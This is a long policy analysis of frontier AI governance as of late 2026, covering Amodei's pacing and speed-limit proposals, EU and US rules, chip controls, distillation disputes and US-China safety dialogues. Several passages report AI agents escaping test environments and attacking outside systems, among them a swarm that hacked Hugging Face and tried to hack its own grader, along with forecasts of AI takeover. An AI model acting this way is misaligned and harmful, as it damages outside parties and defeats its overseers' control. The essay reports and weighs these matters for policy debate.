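California's law does not set a level of danger at which a developer must stop. A company breaks the law if it fails to publish a framework, ignores the one it published or misleads people about its risks. A company that follows a weak framework may well be acting legally. In Europe, a signatory has to decide that the risk is acceptable, but it also proposes the criteria for that decision. The Commission's power to intervene matters most when those criteria allow too much risk.

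Thresholds based on computing power also become outdated. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations, so a dangerous model could eventually fall below the threshold.

The state laws may not last in their present form. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would bar states from requiring audits, risk transparency and incident reporting. However, one of its sponsors has said that more protective state laws would stand.

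The European rules are also disputed. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and attacked outside systems. By October 2026 the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers doubt that it can do much about the answers, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026), because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market. These incidents happened at that stage.

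The best reply is in the Act's preamble, which exempts models that a company uses purely internally, but only if the use doesn't affect people's rights. It also provides that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. A model that breaks into someone else's computers is hard to describe as purely internal. But a preamble only guides interpretation, so the lawyers have a serious point. If they're right, Europe's rules are weakest when a model first acquires a dangerous ability.

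### Amodei's argument for slowing down

A frontier safety framework applies to one model at a time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that this isn't enough if the whole industry is moving faster than safety research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gives two reasons for changing his mind over the summer.

The first was recursive self-improvement, which he thought was starting to happen and could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was July's break-in at Hugging Face. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the company without being asked to, and also tried to hack the system that graded them. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that a more capable swarm with the same faults could, within 6 to 12 months, take over much of the internet through a network of hijacked computers. This is a forecast. The incident shows that the faults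 are real, but not how quickly such swarms will become more capable.

People have proposed pausing AI since 2023. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, which left researchers little to study. Current models misbehave in ways worth studying, and he believes an extra year or two of work on them would greatly reduce the risk. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists his priorities for the extra time as better-run operations, alignment, tests, and interpretability (working out what happens inside a model).

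He proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, as banks sometimes do for their supervisors. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would then seek an agreement that included authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step at once. According to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised evaluators similar access, and Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote "Dario is right".

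On 30 November Amodei (2026) turned the plan into proposals for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* names five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The proposals would go well beyond current American law. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, notes that companies would have to assess risks whenever they started to train a frontier model or use it internally, not just when they released it. Government testers or licensed private ones could block a release or even an internal training run. This would close the gap that the lawyers see in the European rules.

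### The speed limit

Under the new idea, a company that finishes a much more capable model would have to wait before using it to help build the next one. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which slows a chain reaction without shutting it down.

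Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day version for models that advance the frontier, during which they can still do safety research. Amodei admits that this is short, and *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the period could get longer. He argues, in a passage quoted in Reece's *Today's AI safety posts* (2026), that even two weeks would prevent the tightest loop, in which a new model immediately starts improving its successor.

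Suppose a company finishes a new frontier model every 60 days. A 14-day wait would keep each model out of this research for about a quarter of that time, which is a modest delay. A 60-day wait would keep it out until its successor was ready, so any AI that helped people build a new model would be at least two generations older than that model. The longer wait would therefore change how companies build AI, while the shorter one would mostly give people time to examine a model before it starts work. Older models could still do the research under either wait, so progress could still be very fast.

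At the same time, Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It paused general releases of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better, and Parekh reports that it was moving more than 100 additional technical staff to safety and security work. Amodei calls the six weeks substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

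### Altman's version

A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay, *People must remain in control of the future*. They call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but they also want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Their reason is that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if they could not understand it. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve.

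As Reece points out, Amodei worries more about how fast AI advances, while Altman and Brockman worry more about how much smarter than people it should get. These concerns lead to different rules, since a waiting period does not limit how capable AI can eventually become, and a limit on capability could still let companies race until they reached it.

OpenAI also wants developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each in a series of capability thresholds. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models are doing. OpenAI suggests measuring capability using perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between companies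 and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also calculates its figures on its own internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

The larger disagreement is about who should set the standards. OpenAI proposes that companies agree on them, but doesn't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke them. Amodei wants a law because he doesn't trust self-regulation to be enough. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier paper, describes four ways to make companies pause after a model fails a safety test: public pressure, an agreement among developers, a shared auditor, or a legal duty. OpenAI's proposal is closest to the agreement among developers, and Amodei's to the legal duty.

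Companies could make an agreement without waiting for Congress, which is part of its appeal. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI says it paused training of its most capable models in September, even though this put it at a real competitive disadvantage and it didn't know whether other companies followed comparable standards. Shared standards would help with both problems.

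But competitors who agree to hold back a product may look like a cartel. Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that American antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. Felstead (2025) had argued in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust action may deter even cooperation that plainly benefits the public. Amodei suggests limited exemptions for safety work. So even OpenAI's version, which gives governments no specific role, would probably need some help from them.

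### Who objects in the West

Many company leaders support pacing, but not all do. According to Parekh, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also backed the September essay within hours, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia dissented. Mark Zuckerberg's Meta has resisted this approach for longer. In July 2025 it refused to sign the EU's Code, arguing that parts of the Code went beyond the AI Act. That month Zuckerberg published an essay promising "personal superintelligence" for everyone, though he accepted that this would raise new safety concerns.

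Backing the idea doesn't commit anyone to much. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and Musk's xAI has raised $20 billion to build faster.

Some critics think the rules would mainly protect the companies that ask for them. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, argues that rules for laboratories with "armies of lawyers" let incumbents write the terms and keep competitors out. When Anthropic called for the option of a slowdown in June, David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, accused it of racing ahead while asking the government to save people from Anthropic. The AI researcher Gary Marcus called the proposal a "cost-free piece of rhetoric" ahead of the company's share sale. Both remarks are in Outlook Business's *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*.

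Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* raised the same suspicion about a market leader that wants rivals to stop, and judged Anthropic's leaders sincere. But a well-meant rule can still protect incumbents. A better reply to the suspicion is that the laws and proposals apply only to companies at or near the frontier. A rule that begins at $500 million in revenue would not apply to a video start-up. A challenger that wanted to train a frontier model would face the extra costs, but it would already need enormous sums for computing.

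Amodei's other positions also fit poorly with the charge. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that obeying AI legislation should not shield companies from lawsuits. A company seeking protection would normally ask for the opposite.

Marcus's complaint was fair in June and is weaker now that Anthropic has delayed a model. But investors don't seem to have minded the delay. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement.

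Le Pogam also makes the harder-to-answer objection that Amodei discusses at length how to align AI, but not how to align the officials who could block it. Audits and courts could limit abuse, and companies already make these decisions with less outside scrutiny. Even so, a government that disliked a particular company would be strongly tempted to abuse a power to stop any training run.

Mowshowitz, by contrast, thinks the proposals may be too weak. He supports the five principles but doubts that a law can make a company write an honest risk report. He points out that Anthropic already has a compliance framework for California that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so a company can satisfy the law with one process and manage its risks seriously through another. He also says that outside evaluators, who were supposed to verify all the other steps, have not received the full access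 that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, partly because the companies want to protect their trade secrets.

Many employees of the companies want something more limited than either man's plan. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* describes a letter in which 1,224 employees of frontier companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be good, although the group's earlier plan put international coordination first.

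Amodei still rejects a full stop. He gives three reasons: AI has great benefits, he believes that companies can build it safely, and authoritarian states must not get there first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that companies could build AI safely. Mowshowitz says Amodei does not explain why he believes this or how he would notice if he were wrong. He also asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party, including China. The concern about authoritarian states would then no longer apply, and Amodei would have only his other two reasons for opposing a pause.

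## Rivalry as a reason to refuse limits: the American and Chinese versions

In his essay, Amodei calls for AI companies to slow down and for democracies to stay ahead of China. Many people in Washington accept only the second aim. They think a Chinese lead would be more dangerous than anything American companies are likely to build, so they see limits on those companies as a threat to safety. Chinese officials and state newspapers read the essay as an attempt by the front-runner to stop others from catching up. Both sides therefore have a reason to refuse limits the other proposes, and each side's actions strengthen the other's argument.

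### The American version: the lead is the protection

President Trump has put the argument most bluntly. According to ETV Bharat, on 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei's essay, he called concerns about AI a "global warming scam", claimed that China would benefit from restrictions and wrote "Whoever wins AI, wins!" *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he told the United Nations General Assembly the following week that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. It also reports that on 24 September, shortly before meeting Xi at the White House, he posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and added "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" Prosecutors at the Department of Justice (DOJ) mostly act after someone has broken a law, so this guardrail would do little to prevent a catastrophe.

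People who take the risks seriously make a better case. They argue that AI powerful enough to be dangerous will also give its owner a large military and economic advantage. If the United States slows down and China doesn't, the dangerous technology still arrives, but an authoritarian government controls it first. A lead also leaves time for testing, because a country that is a year ahead can test for six months without losing its lead. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) recommends extending the American lead, partly for this reason and partly to strengthen the American position in negotiations.

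Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was also the best protection against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

A lead over China in AI may well help the United States against a Chinese attack, but it helps much less when an American system goes wrong, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the UN Security Council that the safeguards on closed American models blocked his team's attempts to defend itself, so the team used an open Chinese model instead.

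Another weakness of the argument about time is that somebody has to be willing to use the time. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, as saying the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts". By that reasoning, the United States could never spare a month. Qian thinks the implicit answer to how big the lead should be is "the larger, the better", and that many of the fears behind that answer rest on weak evidence. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power can't replace the advanced chips that China lacks.

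Some of the people who promoted the idea of a race also profited from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Palantir and Scale AI, which sell to the military, urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China and won several government contracts. This doesn't make the argument wrong, but Americans who dismiss Chinese complaints about commercial motives should probably keep it in mind.

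### How Washington defends the lead

The main tool is control over chips. Companies train frontier models on tens of thousands of specialised processors, and the best depend on American designs. Bessent says the most advanced chip China can buy, with a licence, is Nvidia's second-tier H200, and that Chinese companies have ordered few. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said in May that it would be "dumb" to sell cutting-edge technology to a country that could "reverse engineer it and leapfrog it", according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai.

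Until November, Chinese companies could get around the export controls by renting chips in data centres abroad, such as in Malaysia. The chips never entered China, and the Commerce Department had advised that selling access to computing power was not an export. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that China can use computing power equal to about 4.6 million Nvidia H100 chips, including the equivalent of about 1 million rented abroad, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews.

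The department published a rule against this on 16 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China or certain other countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100 or H200 chips, which is tiny by frontier AI standards. The rule can also apply to chips already in place. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre's owner may need a new licence if the centre starts renting them to a Chinese company. Most shipments of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences.

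The Commerce Department said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes as a sign that the administration was divided over it. The rule also ended a Biden-era control on exporting the parameters of advanced models, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Dropping that control is odd if the aim is to protect a lead in models, although the government had never enforced the wider package that contained it.

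The rental restrictions seem to be having some effect. Tom's Hardware reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu has allegedly postponed releases for lack of chips, while data centres elsewhere in Asia have spare computing power. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to NDTV, but Xi was conciliatory when he met Trump in Shenzhen a few days later.

It's harder to say whether the controls will protect the lead for long. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* warns that they may push China to build its own advanced chip industry, which Washington could not cut off. If AI takes more than a decade to transform the world, the controls could do more harm than good. By contrast, the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that even if Huawei made a hundred times as many AI chips by 2027, it would not reach half of Nvidia's output. Epoch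 AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable high-speed memory, now the main obstacle for Huawei, to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. But it also expects Nvidia to get much more computing out of each unit of memory, which would keep Huawei far behind. The controls therefore look like a reasonable bet for the next few years but a more doubtful one after that.

### The limits Washington already imposes

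Trump's government already interferes with frontier AI far more than his posts suggest. In June 2026 he issued an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which the government could examine top models up to 30 days before release. Although the order disclaimed any licensing requirement, Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that one emerged in practice.

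The clearest example came on 12 June, when the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI*, a China Daily commentary by Wang and Zhang (2026), explains that the government demanded an end to access for all foreign nationals. Anthropic had no practical way to check every user's nationality, so it took both models offline everywhere until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to Lawfare.

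The June order against Anthropic fits the argument for keeping the lead, because it concerned who could use the models. A 30-day examination, by contrast, could reveal that a model helps people of any nationality make pathogens. So the administration accepts some limits, provided it sets them itself and can change them at will.

That discretion makes the American system hard for others to copy or trust. Chinese regulators can't adopt, or even criticise, a test they haven't seen, and in November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

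American diplomacy also differs from the president's public statements. On 20 September, two days before Trump rejected global control at the United Nations, Bessent proposed a system for reporting AI incidents to China. Such a system falls far short of global control, but proposing it implies that the Justice Department isn't a sufficient guardrail.

### The Chinese version: restraint keeps China behind

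Chinese state media responded to the September essays within days. China Daily, the main English-language state newspaper, called the appeals from Amodei, Altman and Musk a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. Its editorial, quoted by Channel NewsAsia, compared their plan to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". Global Times, a nationalist tabloid, described Anthropic's proposal as a "Cold War playbook" that would hold China back with technological barriers and "regulatory monopolies". The Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun was less specific, saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" served nobody.

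The complaint predates the pacing debate. Writing in the state-run Science and Technology Daily in May, Tang and Hu (2026) said in *Anthropic's Bid to Curb China's AI Sector Serves Its Own Business Interests* that the company was protecting its commercial interests. They were responding to Anthropic's argument, in a paper, that tighter chip controls and other measures could lock in an American lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

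Amodei openly calls it "a key part of pacing" to keep the democracies' lead over autocracies "as large as possible", so the Chinese case doesn't depend on a hidden motive. Under his plan, American companies would slow down by less than their lead, while chip controls and measures against copying widened that lead. China would then have to negotiate from further behind, so a Chinese official could believe everything Amodei says about the dangers and still reject these terms.

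The history of the controls adds to the suspicion. American officials used to describe their policy of strictly controlling a few technologies as a "small yard" with a "high fence". According to another analysis from Fudan University, the yard kept growing as officials added chips, equipment, software and memory, and the target became the whole process by which China develops frontier AI. In Trump's second term, according to the same analysis, Washington has moved on to competing for dominance over the global AI ecosystem. The November rule, which covers data centres anywhere in the world, fits this description.

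Other countries share some of the concern. Pakistan, a founding member of the AI cooperation organisation that China launched in July, warned the Security Council against letting safety measures become "instruments of denial of technology", according to Roytburg. A poorer country might reasonably worry that rules meant to restrict dangerous models will also limit its access to useful ones.

Global Times also argued that shutting China out would increase the cost of trial and error and the risk of losing control of AI. This safety argument deserves more attention than the newspaper's talk of a new Cold War. Chinese developers who can't learn how American companies fixed a dangerous fault may have to discover the fault themselves.

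But the containment argument explains only part of what Amodei proposes. His limits would apply to American companies first, and Anthropic has already delayed its own next model, which is hard to explain as an attempt to hold back a competitor. Even if his motive is selfish, his warning could still be true.

Beijing has also warned about losing control of AI. TC260 published the third version of its Framework, which includes a passage on accelerating self-improvement, on the same day that Guo complained of fearmongering. The next day Guo said that AI's rapid development made it important to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control", a view close to Amodei's.

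These positions are compatible if Beijing's real objection is to who makes the rules. Guo also said that no country or company could find effective solutions alone, and that the United Nations should have the main role. China has accepted delay when its own regulator was in charge. In 2023, Chinese companies held back chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules on generative AI. That delayed products, not research, so it doesn't show that Beijing would accept a limit on training.

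The state press isn't uniformly hostile either. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May, People's Daily, the Party's official newspaper, called AI a "new frontier" for cooperation with the United States (Tian, 2026, *World does not want 'AI Iron Curtain', China's Communist Party mouthpiece says*). That statement is probably a better guide to what the leadership would negotiate about than a Global Times editorial.

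### The dispute over copied models

The most bitter part of the rivalry is now over companies that distil a competitor's model without permission. To distil a model, a developer sends it a huge number of questions and trains another model to imitate the answers. Companies often do this with their own models. DeepSeek, for instance, trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one and raised the small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6 to 45.8 percent, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

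On 8 September 2026, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American AI models on an industrial scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) alleges that they have extracted billions of tokens (pieces of text) from these models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". It also alleges that the companies used intermediaries to get around restrictions on users in China. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy.

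*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that China rejected the accusation as "groundless". A month earlier, China Daily's *Washington's acute AI paradox* (2026) had made the reverse charge, that Americans distill Chinese models while blaming China.

A flat denial of distillation is hard to believe. Anthropic says that five Chinese companies collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, has banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models, which suggests that someone was tempted to do it. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, the Chinese outlet LatePost paraphrased him as saying that copying Claude would help the company close the gap but hardly ever overtake.

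The American account has weak points too. Being aware of copying is much less than directing it, and the agencies call even awareness only likely. They also date DeepSeek's copying for two of its models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, yet they list among the sources Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic didn't release until the end of September 2025. This may just be a drafting error. The claim that distillation is the core of Chinese AI is also hard to reconcile with Chinese laboratories' original work on making models more efficient.

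Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, matters for safety because it can copy the model's abilities without its safeguards, such as the classifiers that screen those answers. Anthropic argues that Chinese companies were releasing models close to the frontier without guardrails against misuse. If so, an American company could follow its safety framework fully and still see a similar ability appear elsewhere, without safeguards, some months later.

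But the agencies also describe distillation as a threat to "U.S. technological leadership". This sounds to a Chinese official like the containment argument, made in an American document. Another Fudan University analysis claims that Washington has used the issue to unite its own agencies and Congress behind a common agenda.

The defences against copying could also hinder joint safety work. The agencies advise American companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation. A Chinese laboratory testing an American model for dangerous abilities would probably send it thousands of unusual questions, which would look like distillation to the American company. The laboratory might then get altered answers and draw the wrong conclusions about the model. Shared testing would need an agreed exception, and the two sides don't currently trust each other enough to make one easily. George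 Chen of the advisory firm The Asia Group told Lim and Kok that the official talks could take up distillation later, once there was some mutual trust.

### Does the computing gap make a slowdown safer?

The United States has far more computing power than China. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site's computing power at the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, rising to 141,000 in early 2028. The researchers estimated how much power the buildings could use from satellite images of the cooling equipment, then used that to estimate the number of chips. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, Epoch doesn't expect the gap to close this decade.

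This compares only two sites, but national estimates also show a large gap. 80,000 Hours puts US AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's. China's total is uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* used two independent methods to reach an estimate of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, well below the Institute for Progress's later figure. It describes its estimate as reliable only to within a factor of ten.

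Chinese models are only about six or seven months behind American ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese laboratories to cyclists riding in a leader's slipstream. They can distil American models, use methods that American companies have already proved, read published research and benefit from leaks. ChinaTalk estimates that they would be 13 or 14 months behind without these advantages.

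If that's right, an American slowdown would slow China down as well. If American companies finished their models on time but released each one six months later, Chinese laboratories would wait six months longer for something new to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the American lead, though ChinaTalk doubts they would eliminate it. Each step up in ability takes several times as much computing power as the last, so a company that gives up half its chips loses much less than half its progress.

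Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* reached a similar conclusion in 2025. It estimated that a tenfold advantage in computing amounted to a lead of one to two years, and that the effect of safety rules on the race was "so small that even the sign is uncertain". The rules it discussed were milder than the ones Amodei now proposes.

The computing gap makes a temporary American slowdown fairly safe, but an indefinite one less so. A single three-month delay is much shorter than a seven-month lead, but a permanent speed limit causes a new delay with every generation of models. After a few generations the total would exceed the lead, unless China really does depend on American progress. That dependence could weaken as Chinese companies get better chips and do more original research.

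The same gap makes a slowdown less attractive to China. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit?* (2026) cites a Stanford index on which the top American model's advantage fell from more than 1,300 points in May 2023 to 39 in March 2026, and notes that countries in this position don't usually agree to slow down. The gap has since grown, which probably makes Beijing even less willing to accept a rule that would preserve it.

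China has more reason to accept a cap on AI capability than a shared limit on the rate of progress. If both countries had to advance at the same slow rate, China would stay in second place. Under a cap, American companies would reach the maximum first, and China could then catch up. That chance to catch up would also make a cap harder for Washington to accept.

The obvious bargain, more chips for China in return for accepting limits, would require Washington to give up the advantage that makes a slowdown look safe to Americans. Roytburg reports that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029.

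## The view that both sides share the same worries, and the objections to it

Many scientists and policy researchers in both countries think that, despite the rivalry, Chinese and Western experts fear the same few disasters and differ mainly in how they describe and rank them. If so, the two governments could cooperate to prevent those disasters without resolving their disputes over chips, Taiwan or democracy.

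Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), writes that many experts she has met from China and the U.S. have similar concerns, whatever their politics (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, 2026). She singles out AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological misuse, and also worries that a government could mistake another country's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack.

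Two American authors, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), agree in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* that experts on both sides share "a very general understanding" of the harms and the countermeasures. People with such a general understanding can agree that AI might help a terrorist make a virus but disagree about how likely that is and who should prevent it.

### What the scientists have signed

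The best evidence of agreement comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Four computer scientists started these meetings in 2023: Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell of UC Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a Tsinghua professor and former president of Baidu. Participants have signed a joint statement at every meeting. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* covers the first four, and Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) covers the fifth.

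| Meeting | Main points of the statement |
|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Uncontrolled development of frontier AI could pose unacceptable risks to humanity |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Nobody should develop AI that can copy or improve itself autonomously, seek power, deceive its creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks |
| Venice, September 2024 | AI safety is a "global public good", and states should prepare together for emergencies |
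| Shanghai, July 2025 | Some existing systems already show the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' control |
| London, April 2026 | People with minimal technical skill will gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year, and biological misuse is not far behind |

The scientists' statements have become more specific. In Oxford they called for cooperation, which hardly anyone opposes, but in London they made a dated forecast that people will be able to check by the spring of 2027.

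Some of the signatories work in industry or for the state. The chief executive of Zhipu and the head of research at ByteDance signed the Beijing statement. A co-founder of StepFun, a researcher from Anthropic and two people from the state think tank CAICT signed the Shanghai one. It's unclear whether signing changed anyone's plans. The Beijing statement said AI should not improve itself autonomously, but by September 2026 both TC260 and Dario Amodei thought AI was starting to improve itself.

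People who attend a meeting about extreme risks are also likely to worry about them already. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes a wider range of views. Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China, said in 2022 that people had already lost control of AI while it was still rudimentary, but he dismissed the risk that anyone would misuse it to create weapons. Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of AI, signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, but later said that one shouldn't blunt a spear for being too sharp but should build stronger shields. Even the Chinese scientists who speak most about safety don't all fear the same things or want the same remedies.

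### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

The Brookings Institution in Washington and CISS have held unofficial talks on AI and national security since October 2019. Diplomats call such talks "Track II" because the participants don't represent their governments. By June 2026 they had met 14 times, and each side had produced three reports on terminology. Brookings values the talks because they let people explore new issues before governments have fully developed their positions.

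In 2026 members of both delegations published essays on the misuse of AI by terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, Chan lists seven dangers, including phishing, deepfakes and small autonomous drones, and is particularly concerned about biological weapons. He also warns of "safety arbitrage", in which attackers look for the country whose models have the weakest restrictions.

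Qi Haotian, from the Chinese delegation, accepts Chan's core assessment but puts more emphasis on weak institutions. He thinks the worst dangers arise when capable models are used where institutions are weak. For example, an AI tool for designing biological molecules is most dangerous where laboratories are poorly supervised and materials cross borders easily. He also wants to avoid broad limits on the spread of AI, because they could hold back poorer countries.

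This fits the claim that the two sides differ mostly in framing, but that difference can lead to different policies. Someone who thinks the main danger is the model will want to restrict it, while someone more worried about a badly run laboratory may be content to release the model and inspect the laboratory. Qi narrows the gap by suggesting that both countries start with safeguards on model outputs about chemistry and biology, which is close to Chan's first proposal.

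Michael O'Hanlon, an American contributor, agrees with Chan about the dangers but doubts that the proposed cooperation will be enough. Biological laboratories and computers don't need the large, distinctive sites that nuclear programmes do. He points out that a way of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention has "proven elusive". Two countries can therefore share a worry for decades without finding a way to verify what the other is doing.

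### Company pledges and a Chinese safety association

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, endorsed AI Safety Commitments from an industry alliance that works closely with CAICT. They promised to fund safety teams, test their models, protect their data and infrastructure, be more transparent, and support frontier safety research. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) called this the strongest collective position on safety that Chinese industry had yet taken.

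The closest international equivalent is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit, which Zhipu signed at the time and two other Chinese companies joined later. Signatories promise to set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The Chinese text puts less emphasis on thresholds, so a company could probably comply by running tests without ever saying what result would stop a release.

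The alliance and CAICT revised the commitments in July 2025. Companies now also promise to assess misuse in "high-risk scenarios" and to take part in international discussions, but the revised text no longer mentions agents or robots by name. Five more companies joined. CAICT published summaries of what the companies were doing, but AI Safety in China found them too generic to reveal much about any one company. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking skills without publishing the results (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*).

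In February 2025, eight universities, laboratories and think tanks launched CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the Western AI safety institutes, at an event beside the Paris AI summit. The English and Chinese versions of its launch document both mention "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". Both also call for early warning, but only the English version mentions "thresholds".

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that in mid-2025 the association seemed to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, and its website was only in English. The British institute started with £50 million a year and has more than 100 staff. Some of the association's members, such as Shanghai AI Lab, test models themselves. An official from the state economic planner confirmed in July 2025 that the founders had government support.

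Chinese experts have also worked on the *International AI Safety Report*. China's nominee sat on the advisory panel, Ya-Qin Zhang was a senior adviser to the 2026 edition, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was one of the writers. According to Bengio and colleagues, the panel gave only technical feedback and endorsed no policy. They list Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI among the industry reviewers, but no Chinese company. Tsinghua CISS has since suggested using the report's three categories of risk to organise the official US-China talks. It considers the main obstacle to those talks more political than technical.

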